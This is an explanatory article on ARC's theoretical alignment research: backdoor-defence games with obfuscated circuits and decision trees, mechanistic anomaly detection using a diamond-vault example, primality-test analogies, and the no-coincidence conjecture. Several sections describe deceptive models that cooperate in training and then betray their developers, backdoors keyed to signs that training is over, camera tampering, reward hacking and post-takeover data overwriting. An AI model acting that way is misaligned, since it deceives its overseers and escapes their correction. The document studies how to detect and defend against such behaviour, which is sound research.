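The problem becomes much easier if the learner can choose which inputs to have labelled, because they can then flip one bit at a time and see whether the output changes. A defender in ARC's game can do this, since they have the tree and can run it on any input. With such queries, known algorithms efficiently learn polynomial-size trees under uniform inputs, so a defender could already have won by learning. The depth check is much faster because it takes one evaluation and no examples, while learning algorithms generally need at least about *n* examples.

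There is now strong evidence that decision trees are hard to learn from random examples when the distribution is arbitrary. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn them if learning with errors (LWE) is hard enough. This assumption is stronger than usual because LWE must resist some algorithms that run for much longer than polynomial time. Earlier evidence rested on less widely studied assumptions.

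Vardi's proof shows how to use a learning algorithm to break encryption. Anyone can encrypt random bits with a public key, which produces labelled examples where the ciphertext is the input and the bit is the label. An algorithm that learns to predict the labels has learned to decrypt. Decryption normally depends on the whole ciphertext, which is more than a small tree can handle. Vardi therefore expands each ciphertext into long tables of partial results for every possible value of each piece of the secret key. For a given key, decryption uses only a few entries, always in the same places, so a small tree can do it.

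These expanded ciphertexts are far from uniform, and Vardi lists the uniform case as an open question. Small trees might therefore still be easy to learn from uniform inputs, the case where the depth check works. The depth check might fail on the arbitrary inputs that Vardi's theorem covers. Christiano and colleagues say that finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable is a central challenge for later research. Given Vardi's theorem, small trees would be such a class if someone found an efficient defence for them under every distribution.

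### What this implies for trained networks

The theorem about circuits rules out an efficient defence that works for every circuit, but leaves open one that works for every network that gradient descent will ever produce. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to create anything as precise as an obfuscated punctured function.

ARC nevertheless takes the result as a warning. It finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in a looser sense, and points out that interpretability researchers still cannot understand most of what networks do. This is fairly weak evidence, because the theorem concerns what any efficient algorithm can do, and a network that people find hard to understand could still be easy for the right algorithm to analyse.

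A defender who had the original key *K* could compute *F*(*K*, *x*\*), compare it with the circuit's answer and catch every trigger. The attacker must have held *K* at some point to build the backdoor. Similarly, a developer can observe all of a network's training, including the data and every intermediate weight, and some of that information may serve the same purpose as the key. The Alignment Research Center's current plan to monitor training for new structure follows this idea. So far it is only an analogy, because the theorem involves a specific secret that reveals the backdoor, and nobody has shown that the record of an ordinary training run must contain such a secret.

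Christiano and colleagues place more hope in defences like the depth check than in relearning, which could reproduce the deception. They call such defences *mechanistic* because they examine how the function computes its answer on the current input. A mechanistic defence might detect the part of the network that recognises that training is over, because that part would be active on the trigger but inactive on most other inputs, just as few inputs reach a decision tree's deepest leaves.

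The depth check still relies on the trigger being random, but only to ensure that the original tree handles the trigger in a shallow leaf. For deceptive alignment, the corresponding assumption would be that a cooperative model doesn't treat signs that training is over as special. This seems more believable than the assumption behind voting, which is that the trigger resembles the inputs used to train the new copies. But it is still an assumption, and real networks have no obvious equivalent of a leaf's depth.

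### Looking for rare patterns in formulas

One natural way to extend the depth check is to look at every gate in a circuit and flag the current input if some gate receives a combination of values that it hardly ever receives on random inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoor that defeats this method. Writing *ab* for "*a* and *b*", the original formula is *x*₃*x*₄, and the backdoored one is

((*x*₁ or *x*₄*x*₂)*x*₂ or *x*₄*x*₃)*x*₃.

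The two formulas give different outputs only when the first three bits are 1 and the last is 0. The same pattern extends to any number of bits *n*, with the formulas differing on only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs.

The backdoored formula works through the bits in order and carries a running value. If the last bit is 1, this value is the most recent bit, so it keeps changing between 0 and 1. If the last bit is 0, the running value stays at 1 only as long as every bit so far has been 1. On the trigger, it stays at 1 to the end. That whole sequence is rare, but no single gate receives anything unusual, because on random inputs each gate receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight.

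Multiplying out the brackets exposes the backdoor. For *n* bits, the formula becomes

*x*₁*x*₂…*x*ₙ₋₁ or *x*ₙ*x*ₙ₋₁,

and the first term is true on the trigger but on only one random input in 2ⁿ⁻¹. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a mechanistic defence could therefore begin by rewriting the formula. No efficient rewriting method can expose the trigger in every circuit if iO and one-way functions exist, because a defender could use it to win the game that the obfuscated circuits make unwinnable.

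Formulas are a more limited class, equivalent to circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with *n*. An obfuscated circuit may be too deep to qualify. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether polynomial-size formulas are efficiently defendable. No efficient algorithm can learn these formulas from examples if computing cube roots modulo a product of two large primes is hard, so an efficient defence would probably have to use the formula itself.

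## Hidden differences that arise without an attacker

The obfuscated circuits that defeat ARC's defender exist only because someone builds them around a secret key, and ordinary training involves no such person. In 2022 ARC based its main plan on the hope that, without such a person, some efficient algorithm can always tell which reason is at work when a trained network can produce the same output for two clearly different reasons. A simple test for prime numbers suggests how this hope could fail. A few other numbers also pass the test, for quite different reasons, and until the 1970s nobody knew a fast and reliable way to tell them from primes.

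### The diamond in the vault

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Christiano, ARC, November 2022) describes a diamond in a vault and a model that is excellent at predicting what the vault's cameras will show. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) An AI system could use this model to protect the diamond by searching for actions that the model predicts will result in the cameras showing a diamond. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others lead to the same predicted images by feeding the cameras a false picture.

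*Mechanistic anomaly detection* means flagging outputs that a model produces for an unusual reason. The developer collects situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and finds an explanation π for the model's predictions in those situations. For example, π might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. For each new input, the developer checks whether π still accounts for the prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video, the image stays the same only because the thief copied the original, so π no longer accounts for the prediction.

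Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu about the method, describes it as attractive because the developer doesn't need to know in advance what misbehaviour will look like. The input and output may both look ordinary. ARC hoped the method would also catch a deceptive model at the moment it stopped cooperating, and ARC's backdoor game is a simplified version of the same problem.

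Looking for unusual activity inside the network would be easier than finding an explanation. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's approach, Eric Neyman gives two reasons why this may not be enough. A simple outlier detector treats all directions in the network's internal activity as equally important, although some affect its behaviour far more than others. The anomaly may also be in a combination of neurons, such as the product of three neurons' activity, which a linear detector would miss. ARC wanted to use the explanation to choose which features to watch.

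A real explanation would probably contain many separate reasons, some of them bad. ARC therefore sketched a cautious rule, which is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose the model's explanation for a visible diamond in the training data breaks down like this:

| Reason the diamond appears on camera | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 95% |
| A thief came, but the lock held | 4.9% |
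| Someone tampered with the cameras | 0.1% |

The developer doesn't know which reasons are bad, but has prepared the data carefully enough to be confident that bad ones account for less than 1% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of cases could therefore be the full set of good ones. The rule accepts a new prediction only if every such set explains it. Every such set includes the lock, so the rule accepts a case where the lock held. It rejects a case of tampering because the top two reasons, which don't include tampering, cover 99.9% of cases.

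### Two ways to pass a test for primes

This rule is useless unless the developer can efficiently check which reason applies to a given input. In December 2022, Christiano looked for a case where no such check exists. The hardest case he presents in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* is the Fermat primality test.

To test a number *n*, a computer picks a random *a* smaller than *n* and divides *a*ⁿ by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes. Every prime passes. For example, 7 passes with *a* = 3, because 3⁷ is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 3. The number 15 fails with *a* = 2, because 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8. Repeated squaring makes the test fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

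A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because of a theorem of Fermat's: if *p* is prime and does not divide *a*, then *a*ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. The same is true of *a* raised to any multiple of *p* − 1. For 561, the relevant exponent is 560, and it happens to be a multiple of all three numbers needed:

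- for the factor 3, 560 = 280 × 2
- for the factor 11, 560 = 56 × 10
- for the factor 17, 560 = 35 × 16.

So *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by each of the three primes, and multiplying by *a* shows that *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* leave the same remainder. (If one of the primes divides *a*, both remainders are 0.) Therefore *a*⁵⁶¹ − *a* is a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and hence of 561.

A prime *n* passes for a much simpler reason than 561, which passes only because of three coincidences. The only prime factor of *n* is *n* itself, and *n* − 1 is a multiple of itself. There are 78,498 primes below a million and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so someone who tried the test on random numbers would conclude that it detects primes.

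A search for a number with a further property can return one of the exceptions, even though they are rare. Suppose someone asks a computer for a multiple of 3, greater than 3, that passes for every *a*. No prime qualifies, so the search returns 561. ARC fears that a search for plans could go wrong in the same way. If protecting the diamond becomes very difficult while tampering stays easy, most of the plans that lead to the right picture will involve tampering, even if tampering never occurred in the training data.

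A commenter objected that this was a problem of capability rather than alignment, since a model that has never seen a kind of tampering cannot be expected to recognise it. Christiano answered that the model can still predict the tampering's effects. Someone who knows only the Fermat test can correctly predict that 561 will pass, and can find it by searching. Likewise, a model with accurate physics might predict that a new kind of tampering will produce a convincing picture, without representing it as tampering anywhere.

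### From the weaker test to a stronger one

Primes and Carmichael numbers are in fact easy to separate. The Rabin–Miller test looks at how the Fermat test arrives at a remainder of 1. If *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, then *a*²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder whose square is equivalent to 1. For a prime *n*, only 1 and *n* − 1 have this property, while for 561 there are eight such numbers. The test keeps halving the exponent to see whether one of the others turns up. With *a* = 2:

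| Power | Remainder after division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |

The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 cannot be prime. For any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the possible values of *a* show that it is composite, so the chance that twenty random values all fail to do so is less than one in a trillion.

Another test, a randomised version of AKS, replaces the number *a* with *a* + *X*. If *n* is prime, multiplying out (*a* + *X*)ⁿ gives just *a* + *X*ⁿ, because the coefficients in between are multiples of *n*. For 561 with *a* = 1, the coefficient of *X*³ is 187 × 280 × 559, which isn't a multiple of 3 and so can't be a multiple of 561. Multiplying everything out would take too long for a large *n*, so the test treats *X*ʳ as 1 for some small *r*, which keeps the expression short.

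The example therefore doesn't show that two causes can be impossible to separate. Christiano was worried because nobody knows an automatic way to get from the Fermat test to either of the stronger tests. The stronger tests are also more complicated, so gradient descent might find the Fermat test and never find them. ARC would like a recipe that needs less additional information than the Fermat test, perhaps one that only specifies which parts of the test to randomise. Christiano thought this might be possible for AKS. But the recipe would have to produce something that mathematicians didn't know until the 1970s, without using any facts about numbers.

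Randomising does work in another of his examples, about determinants. The determinant of a two-by-two grid of numbers is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other. It can be zero because a whole row is zero, or because the two products cancel, as in 2 × 6 − 3 × 4. We can tell which by replacing each non-zero entry with a new random number and recalculating. The determinant will still be zero if a row is zero, but will almost certainly be non-zero if the products only cancelled by coincidence.

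### Is there always a test?

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* defines *tractability of discrimination* as the conjecture that one can efficiently find a test separating good actions from bad ones, such as a test for whether an action protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. Christiano was inclined to extend this conjecture to any two clearly different mechanisms. *Tractability of explanation* is the separate conjecture that one can efficiently find explanations specific enough to draw the same distinction. Christiano expected that an argument for tractability of discrimination would probably suggest one for tractability of explanation.

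In December 2022, Paul Christiano did not know of any function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known efficient test to tell them apart. But he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the general claim that such tests always exist was both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. ARC points out that a claim about all circuits would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, so it would be surprising if it held. The lack of known counterexamples is also weak evidence, because other mathematicians can't easily look for them until someone defines "distinct mechanisms".

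In a comment on the post, Joe Benton distinguished a weaker and a stronger version of the claim. In the weaker version, every model has some efficient test that tells its mechanisms apart. In the stronger version, an efficient algorithm can take any model and produce that test. Primality satisfies the weaker version because the Rabin–Miller test exists, but nobody has an algorithm that would have produced Rabin–Miller from the Fermat test.

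Obfuscation is a problem for the demanding version. If a program returns 1 when either of two conditions, *A* or *B*, holds, someone with the original code can immediately check which condition caused a 1, but someone with only an obfuscated version may have no efficient way to find out. Christiano accepted this and proposed a compromise, in which the algorithm also receives a hint that is no harder to learn than the model itself. Whoever obfuscated the program had the original, so the hint was available to them. The punctured circuits from ARC's backdoor game don't refute the compromise either, because the attacker's original key would serve as the hint.

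Standard cryptography based on square numbers provides a possible example of a hidden difference that a hint would not obviously reveal. Let *N* be the product of two large primes. The *Jacobi symbol* of a number *x* that shares no factor with *N* is the product of two signs, one for each prime. The sign for a prime is +1 if *x* leaves the same remainder as some square number when divided by that prime, and −1 otherwise. A Jacobi symbol of +1 can therefore come from two pluses or two minuses. For example, when *N* = 3 × 7 = 21, the number 4 gives two pluses and the number 5 gives two minuses.

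A computer can calculate the symbol quickly without knowing the two primes, but cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two ways of getting +1 without knowing them. If *N* is part of the input, a short hint cannot list the factors of every *N*.

Whether this refutes the conjecture depends on what counts as a mechanism. Christiano suggested in the comments that a case is a real mechanism only if every equally simple argument for the output mentions it. Here, an equally simple argument doesn't mention the two cases. Multiplying by a number whose symbol is −1 flips the symbol of every number, so exactly half the numbers must have the symbol +1. By contrast, Christiano knew of no way to work out how often random numbers pass the Fermat test without first working out how common primes are.

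The Jacobi symbol therefore probably isn't a counterexample by his standard. It looks more troubling if every *x* in the training data was a square. "*x* is a square" would then be the natural explanation for every +1, and no efficient test would detect a later input whose +1 was the product of two −1s.

### What else would fail

If no efficient test could recognise tampering, anomaly detection would not be the only casualty. ARC considers several other approaches to alignment.

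- Training a model to answer questions honestly would not work, because gradient descent cannot learn a test that doesn't exist, even if people supply perfectly labelled examples.
- Interpretability would run into the same limit. However well researchers understood the model, they would have no efficient way to tell whether a particular plan looked good because of tampering.
- In debate, AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and in amplification, people use AI assistants to answer harder questions. Neither helps if the best way to plan relies on a predictor that nobody can question. These methods might produce weaker systems instead of dangerous ones, but developers could then be tempted to abandon them.
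- Recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, could still work if the evaluators managed to protect the sensors from attackers with better predictors.

Christiano concluded that a method meant to work at any level of capability would need to use some further fact about tampering. He also thought the problem might stay manageable for a long time, possibly even for fairly superhuman systems.

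Christiano describes three fallback options. The most direct is to make tampering harder than the task by installing many redundant sensors and using AI systems to look for weaknesses. One commenter suggested putting a tag with a secret cryptographic key inside the diamond and having it answer a stream of challenges by laser, so that a thief would have to extract the key or reroute the signal between two frames. ARC worries that a "sensor reading" may in practice be whatever ends up stored in a data centre, which AI systems could overwrite after a successful takeover. Christiano also finds it frightening to rely on a balance of physical power in which the most capable systems would tamper if they could.

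A less demanding option is to make sensors robust enough that nobody tampers with them by accident. A system that tampered would then have to be doing so deliberately, and the part that proposes plans might distinguish tampering from honest work even if the predictor could not, though nobody has shown that it would. This planner might find successful tampering plans without distinguishing them from honest ones, just as the predictor does, although the primality example doesn't easily extend to this case.

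The last option, which Christiano calls a vague catch-all, relies on the intuition that an AI system capable of disempowering people would surely know what it was doing. Unlike the primality of a number, which is close to a brute fact, a diamond in a room has parts, a location and a history that a good model would represent. Researchers could try to define this kind of knowledge and monitor whether a system has it, for instance by checking that the system can still answer detailed questions about the situation.

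### False alarms

Even a perfect test for different mechanisms might not be useful, because good behaviour can also have an unusual cause. In the lock example, suppose thieves had come in only 0.5% of the training cases. A set of reasons without the lock would then cover 99.5% of the cases, and the cautious rule would reject an honest defence. ARC considers these errors manageable, since a developer can lower the 1% threshold if the data are clean enough. It is more concerned about a training set with no robberies, because a clever new defence would be as unfamiliar as tampering and the detector would flag both.

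As a remedy, Christiano suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When an honest defence succeeds, both readings are normal because the diamond is still there, whereas a tamperer has to fake each reading separately. A detector could therefore look for the common cause of the two readings and accept any way of producing normal readings that involves it, even a new one. Whether this works depends on details of explanations that ARC has not settled.

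A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 later published a detailed critique of the plan. The researcher expected false alarms to be common, perhaps occurring whenever a thief used a slightly different drill, while others at ARC expected them only in more outlandish situations. In the researcher's extreme example, a thief attacks with a swarm of nanobots and an AI system defends the diamond with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but it's hard to see why a detector would classify this defence as the usual reason and tampering as an unusual one.

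ARC had a further idea for separating the two, which was to see what happens if only part of a plan is carried out. Half of an honest defence may lose the diamond, but the cameras will agree that it is gone. Half of a tampering plan may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. The former researcher thought this clever but saw several problems:

- The number of possible partial plans grows exponentially, although a good search might get round this.
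- An AI system could hire people to do the tampering, and partial versions of that plan might never produce a contradiction.
- If the thief also attacks the cameras, an honest system has to defend them, and half of its defence would leave the cameras disagreeing. The detector would then flag the honest system.

They also doubted that the method would catch a deceptive model. Such a model cooperates during training because this helps it gain power later, and it betrays its developers for the same reason. A definition of "the usual reason" broad enough to avoid the false alarms would also include the betrayal.

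ARC often studied an easier problem to avoid arguing about definitions. It has two models, one slow and trusted, the other fast and untrusted. An anomaly is an input on which the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. The task is to detect anomalies in about the time the fast model takes, without running the slow one. The former researcher was pessimistic about even this problem. In chess, for example, the slow model could be a search of every continuation, and the fast one a neural network that usually picks the same move. The researcher could not imagine how to match the network's neurons with steps of the search. They worried most that nobody had any idea what the detection algorithm would look like.

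The objection about false alarms seems strongest for a system that must act on its own, because rejecting a plan may mean losing a diamond. It matters less if people can review what the detector flags. *MAD Agenda*, an outside researcher's attempt to make the problem precise, points out that even then, switching off a flagged system could be catastrophic if people depend on it.

### An optional ingredient

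Researchers have tried detectors on real models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes a test of many detectors that use a model's internal features to flag inputs the model handles differently from those in training. The detectors worked well on some tasks but not on others. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report a method that detects backdoors and can distinguish several anomalous mechanisms within a single model. These results show that some differences can be detected in practice. They provide little evidence about the worst case, because a mechanism that no efficient test can detect would not appear among the successful detections or be easy to build into a benchmark.

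In June 2026, Mike Winer wrote for the Alignment Research Center that mechanistic anomaly detection was an optional part of the center's plan and had mostly been put on hold. He wrote that, if it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by means its developers didn't intend. But nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it, and he could not say how it would work, although many of his colleagues were still optimistic.

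Christiano still believes that explanations will make it possible to train models on the causes of good results as well as on the results. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), he writes that ARC has not spent much time on this recently because finding explanations at all will probably be the main bottleneck.

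## Whether a scrambled program still has a short explanation

Someone who scrambles a program knows the original and how they changed it, so they could write an explanation even if nobody else could find one. One way to avoid the hardness results is therefore to ask only whether a short explanation exists. In February 2025 ARC published the computational no-coincidence conjecture, a precise version of this question for circuits.

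### Coincidences and reasons

The conjecture grew out of Timothy Gowers's informal no-coincidence principle, that every outrageous-looking coincidence in mathematics has a reason. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), Gowers asks why mathematicians are so confident of things they cannot prove. For example, nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, but hardly any mathematician doubts it. If 11% of the digits turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect there to be a reason.

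He gives the example of *e* raised to the power π√163, which is within a trillionth of a whole number. Anyone who knew no number theory would think this was extraordinary luck, but 163 has a rare number-theoretic property that explains it.

A reason can explain why something is true without proving it. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians have a good informal understanding of why, but their proof assumes unproven statements stronger than the Riemann hypothesis.

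### The conjecture

In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman applies this idea to *reversible* circuits. Every gate in such a circuit can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. The circuits take and return 3*n* bits. A circuit *C* has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros.

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm *V* that reads a circuit *C* and a string π, and either accepts or rejects, such that:

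- for every circuit *C* that has *P*, *V* accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the size of *C*
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

The string π is the explanation, and *V* checks it. For example, a circuit made of 3*n* NOT gates, one on each wire, has *P* because it turns the *n* zeros at the end of the input into ones, and π only has to contain this fact. ARC believes that π never needs to be much longer than the circuit.

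Neyman describes a random circuit with *n*² layers of *n* gates. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned wires and computes one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions of three bits. ARC doesn't think the details matter much, as long as the circuit is deep enough to mix its inputs well. The choice of gates can matter, though. A commenter pointed out that a circuit made only of standard Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1, always maps an all-zero input to an all-zero output. No such circuit has *P*, so a *V* that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture.

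### How unlikely the property is

Neyman estimates the chance of *P* by treating a random circuit as a completely random permutation of the 3*n*-bit strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is roughly

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For *n* = 10, there are about a million such inputs. On average 1,024 of them would give an output ending in ten zeros, and the chance that none would is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

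Even so, many circuits of this size should have *P* by chance, because the choice of gate functions alone allows about 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ circuits. But as *n* grows, the probability that a random circuit has *P* falls much faster than the number of circuits rises. For *n* = 20, the probability is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰ and there are fewer than 10⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits, so not even one should have *P* by chance. Yet the circuit of NOT gates has it, and ARC infers that any large circuit with *P* has some special structure that produces it.

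Treating circuits as random permutations is itself a guess. Gowers conjectured that no efficient algorithm can tell a long random reversible circuit from a random permutation just by running it. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba, 2026) describes this as still wide open, since a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of efficiently solvable problems. Other researchers had conjectured that a random circuit must pass every efficient test of randomness if its outputs on any four inputs are almost independent and each of its steps is simple enough, but this turned out to be false.

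Researchers have proved that a random circuit's outputs on any small set of inputs are almost independent, and Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, extend such results to circuits with a fixed layout of gates. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, take this as showing that *P* is rare. A short calculation supports them. The number of inputs that violate *P* averages 2ⁿ. If the outputs are close enough to independent in pairs, this number typically varies by only about 2^(*n*/2), and Chebyshev's inequality then limits the chance that no input violates *P* to about 2⁻ⁿ. For *n* = 10, that is about one in a thousand. This bound is much weaker than 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, but it is enough for the conjecture, which makes sense only if fewer than 1% of random circuits have *P*.

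### Versions that ARC discarded

ARC first tried its idea on graphs. Suppose a graph has three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair of points from different groups is linked with probability 1/100. The graph will have about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand, so a count well over ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC proved a no-coincidence principle for this case, but found the reason it held uninteresting and moved on to circuits.

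The first version for circuits used ordinary ones, with *n* input bits and one output bit. The coincidence was that a circuit returned 1 on every input. This failed for two reasons:

- Random ordinary circuits do not behave like random functions. Deep ones mostly return the same value whatever the input, so always returning 1 is not surprising.
- *V* could ignore π, run the circuit on a few inputs and accept if it always got 1. Seven inputs would be enough, because a random function returns 1 on all seven only once in 128 times.

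The next version had 2*n* input bits and *n* output bits, and the coincidence was that the output was never all zeros. Sampling no longer helped *V*, because a random function returns all zeros only about once in 2ⁿ runs. However, random ordinary circuits were still far from random functions. Reversible circuits avoid this problem, since they never give the same output for two different inputs. ARC would revise the conjecture again if somebody found another trick that made it trivial.

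### A weaker form of NP = coNP

One input is enough to prove that a circuit does not have *P*, but a proof that it does must rule out all 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros. If every circuit with *P* had a short proof of this that was easy to check, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists consider false.

For any ordinary circuit *F* that reads *n* bits and returns a single bit, we can build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of *n* bits, *x*, *y* and *z*. The reversible circuit changes nothing if *F*(*x*) = 1 and flips every bit of *z* if *F*(*x*) = 0.

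- If *F* returns 1 on some *x*, then an input with that *x* and a *z* of all zeros comes out unchanged, so *P* fails.
- If *F* returns 0 on every *x*, a *z* of all zeros always becomes all ones, so *P* holds.

*P* therefore holds exactly when *F* is unsatisfiable, meaning that *F* never returns 1. (A footnote in ARC's post mistakenly states the reverse.) Confirming that a circuit is unsatisfiable is as hard as any problem in coNP, so confirming *P* is too.

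If *V* had to reject every circuit without *P*, whatever the explanation, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC doesn't believe NP = coNP, and its conjecture allows *V* to be wrong on up to 1% of random circuits. *V* can therefore accept any circuit with a non-random feature that might lead to *P*.

For example, suppose a circuit leaves the first *n* bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2*n*. Only 2ⁿ cases matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating *P*, so the circuit has *P* with probability about 1/*e*, or 37%. *V* has to accept all the circuits of this kind that have *P*. It may be unable to tell them from the rest, but it can accept every circuit of this kind, because a random circuit almost never leaves *n* bits unchanged.

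If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so disproving it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. A proof may be even less likely. ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has *P* by luck. ARC still hopes to find a particular *V* that people have good reason to trust.

A commenter on ARC's post showed that, with an extra assumption, the conjecture implies the same statement with 99% replaced by any percentage below the share of random circuits that lack *P*. Call a circuit *wrongly flagged* if it lacks *P* but *V* accepts some explanation for it. Because lacking *P* is NP-complete, an efficient translation can turn wrongly flagged circuits into circuits without *P*, and all others into circuits with *P*. A stricter verifier requires one explanation for the circuit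 and another for its translation. Circuits with *P* still pass, but a wrongly flagged circuit passes only if its translation is also wrongly flagged.

The extra assumption is that this check always catches at least some fixed fraction of the wrongly flagged circuits. If it catches 10% each time, 88 rounds reduce the errors from 1% to less than one in a million. But if each translation squares the size of the circuit, the exponent in the running time doubles 88 times. The verifier still runs in polynomial time, but the exponent is far too large for practical use. ARC's Jacob Hilton said the stronger statement is plausible and hardly changed his confidence in the original. The commenter leaned towards thinking both are false.

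### Reasons for doubt

Many theoretical computer scientists also think the conjecture is false, as a respondent for ARC acknowledged in the comments under *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The underlying intuition has critics too. In *Opinion 90*, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger calls it an unproved belief that most mathematicians take for granted. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) uses Gowers's account to argue that the usual picture of how mathematicians work is strange, given what complexity theorists know about proofs.

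One sceptic in the comments argued that most mathematical truths are arbitrary. If a randomly chosen 15,000-bit program is still running after 15,000 steps, there may be no explanation beyond the result of running it. Hilton answered that such facts need no reason because they are not surprising enough. If each of 1,024 possibilities, which take 10 bits to tell apart, has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance. The no-coincidence principle applies only when there are far more successes than expected by chance, and ARC chose *P* so that none should be expected. The sceptic was not persuaded, and replied that every system for checking reasons, like every system for checking proofs, must miss some truths.

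Another commenter asked why a circuit drawn at random from all those with *P* should have a short explanation. ARC had tried drawing small circuits this way, and the structure responsible for *P* was obvious. For large circuits, ARC relies mainly on Gowers's intuition. The experiments seem to be weak evidence, because small circuits have little room for hidden structure. Most circuits with *P* may also achieve it in the simplest ways, but the conjecture covers every circuit with *P*, including any that someone has deliberately disguised.

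The sceptics may find it hard to produce a counterexample. To show that an explicit family of circuits refutes the conjecture, they would have to prove that the circuits have *P*, but *V* could then accept that proof as the explanation. They would therefore probably have to prove that unexplainable circuits exist without identifying any. ARC says a refutation might lead it to give up its belief that neural networks can be explained and look for a new research direction.

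### Random networks in place of random circuits

ARC is mainly interested in neural networks, and Dunbar and Aaronson looked for random networks that behave like random functions. They follow two inputs through a very wide network with random weights and track how similar the signals are at each layer. The correlation between the signals fades to zero exactly when the activation function, which turns a neuron's total input into its output, is nonlinear and has an average output of zero when its inputs follow a bell curve.

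The ReLU function fails this condition because its output is never negative. If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, four ReLU layers raise it to about 0.78, and in a deep enough network all outputs become nearly alike. Subtracting 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, from the output of each neuron makes the average zero. Four layers then lower the correlation from 0.5 to about 0.23. The S-shaped tanh function meets the condition without adjustment.

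Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with *n* inputs, *n* outputs and a depth proportional to log *n*. The coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of 1s and −1s gives an output with all entries negative. As stated, this property is not rare. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so about 37% of random networks would have the property if the outputs were independent. *V* could not accept an explanation for all of these and still reject 99% of networks. Checking only half of the output entries would solve the problem, because a random network would then have the property with probability about e^(−2^(*n*/2)).

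Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. They also note that their networks are a weaker baseline than reversible circuits, because they prove only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, while for those circuits, at polynomial size, it is exponentially small.

Their networks are also untrained. For trained networks, the coincidence ARC wants to explain is that they do so much better on their training data than random networks would. A commenter sketched a conjecture about language models that predict text unusually well, and urged ARC to show that its own conjecture implies something similar.

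### A scrambled circuit keeps its reason

ARC's post does not discuss obfuscation. An obfuscated circuit can have *P* without any visible reason, but an example with *n* = 1 shows why this doesn't make it a counterexample. The three wires carry the bits *a*, *b* and *c*. The original circuit flips all three, so an input that ends in 0 always gives an output that ends in 1. Someone now disguises the circuit without changing what it computes.

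| Change | Gates, in order |
|---|---|
| Original circuit | flip *a*; flip *b*; flip *c* |
| Insert "flip *c* if *a* = 1" twice, so that the two copies cancel | flip *c* if *a* = 1; flip *c* if *a* = 1; flip *a*; flip *b*; flip *c* |
| Move the second copy past "flip *a*", and add "flip *c*" to make up for it | flip *c* if *a* = 1; flip *a*; flip *c* if *a* = 1; flip *c*; flip *b*; flip *c* |
| Remove both "flip *c*" gates, which cancel | flip *c* if *a* = 1; flip *a*; flip *c* if *a* = 1; flip *b* |

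No single gate in the final circuit always flips *c*, but *c* always ends up flipped because *a* is 1 at exactly one of the two conditional gates.

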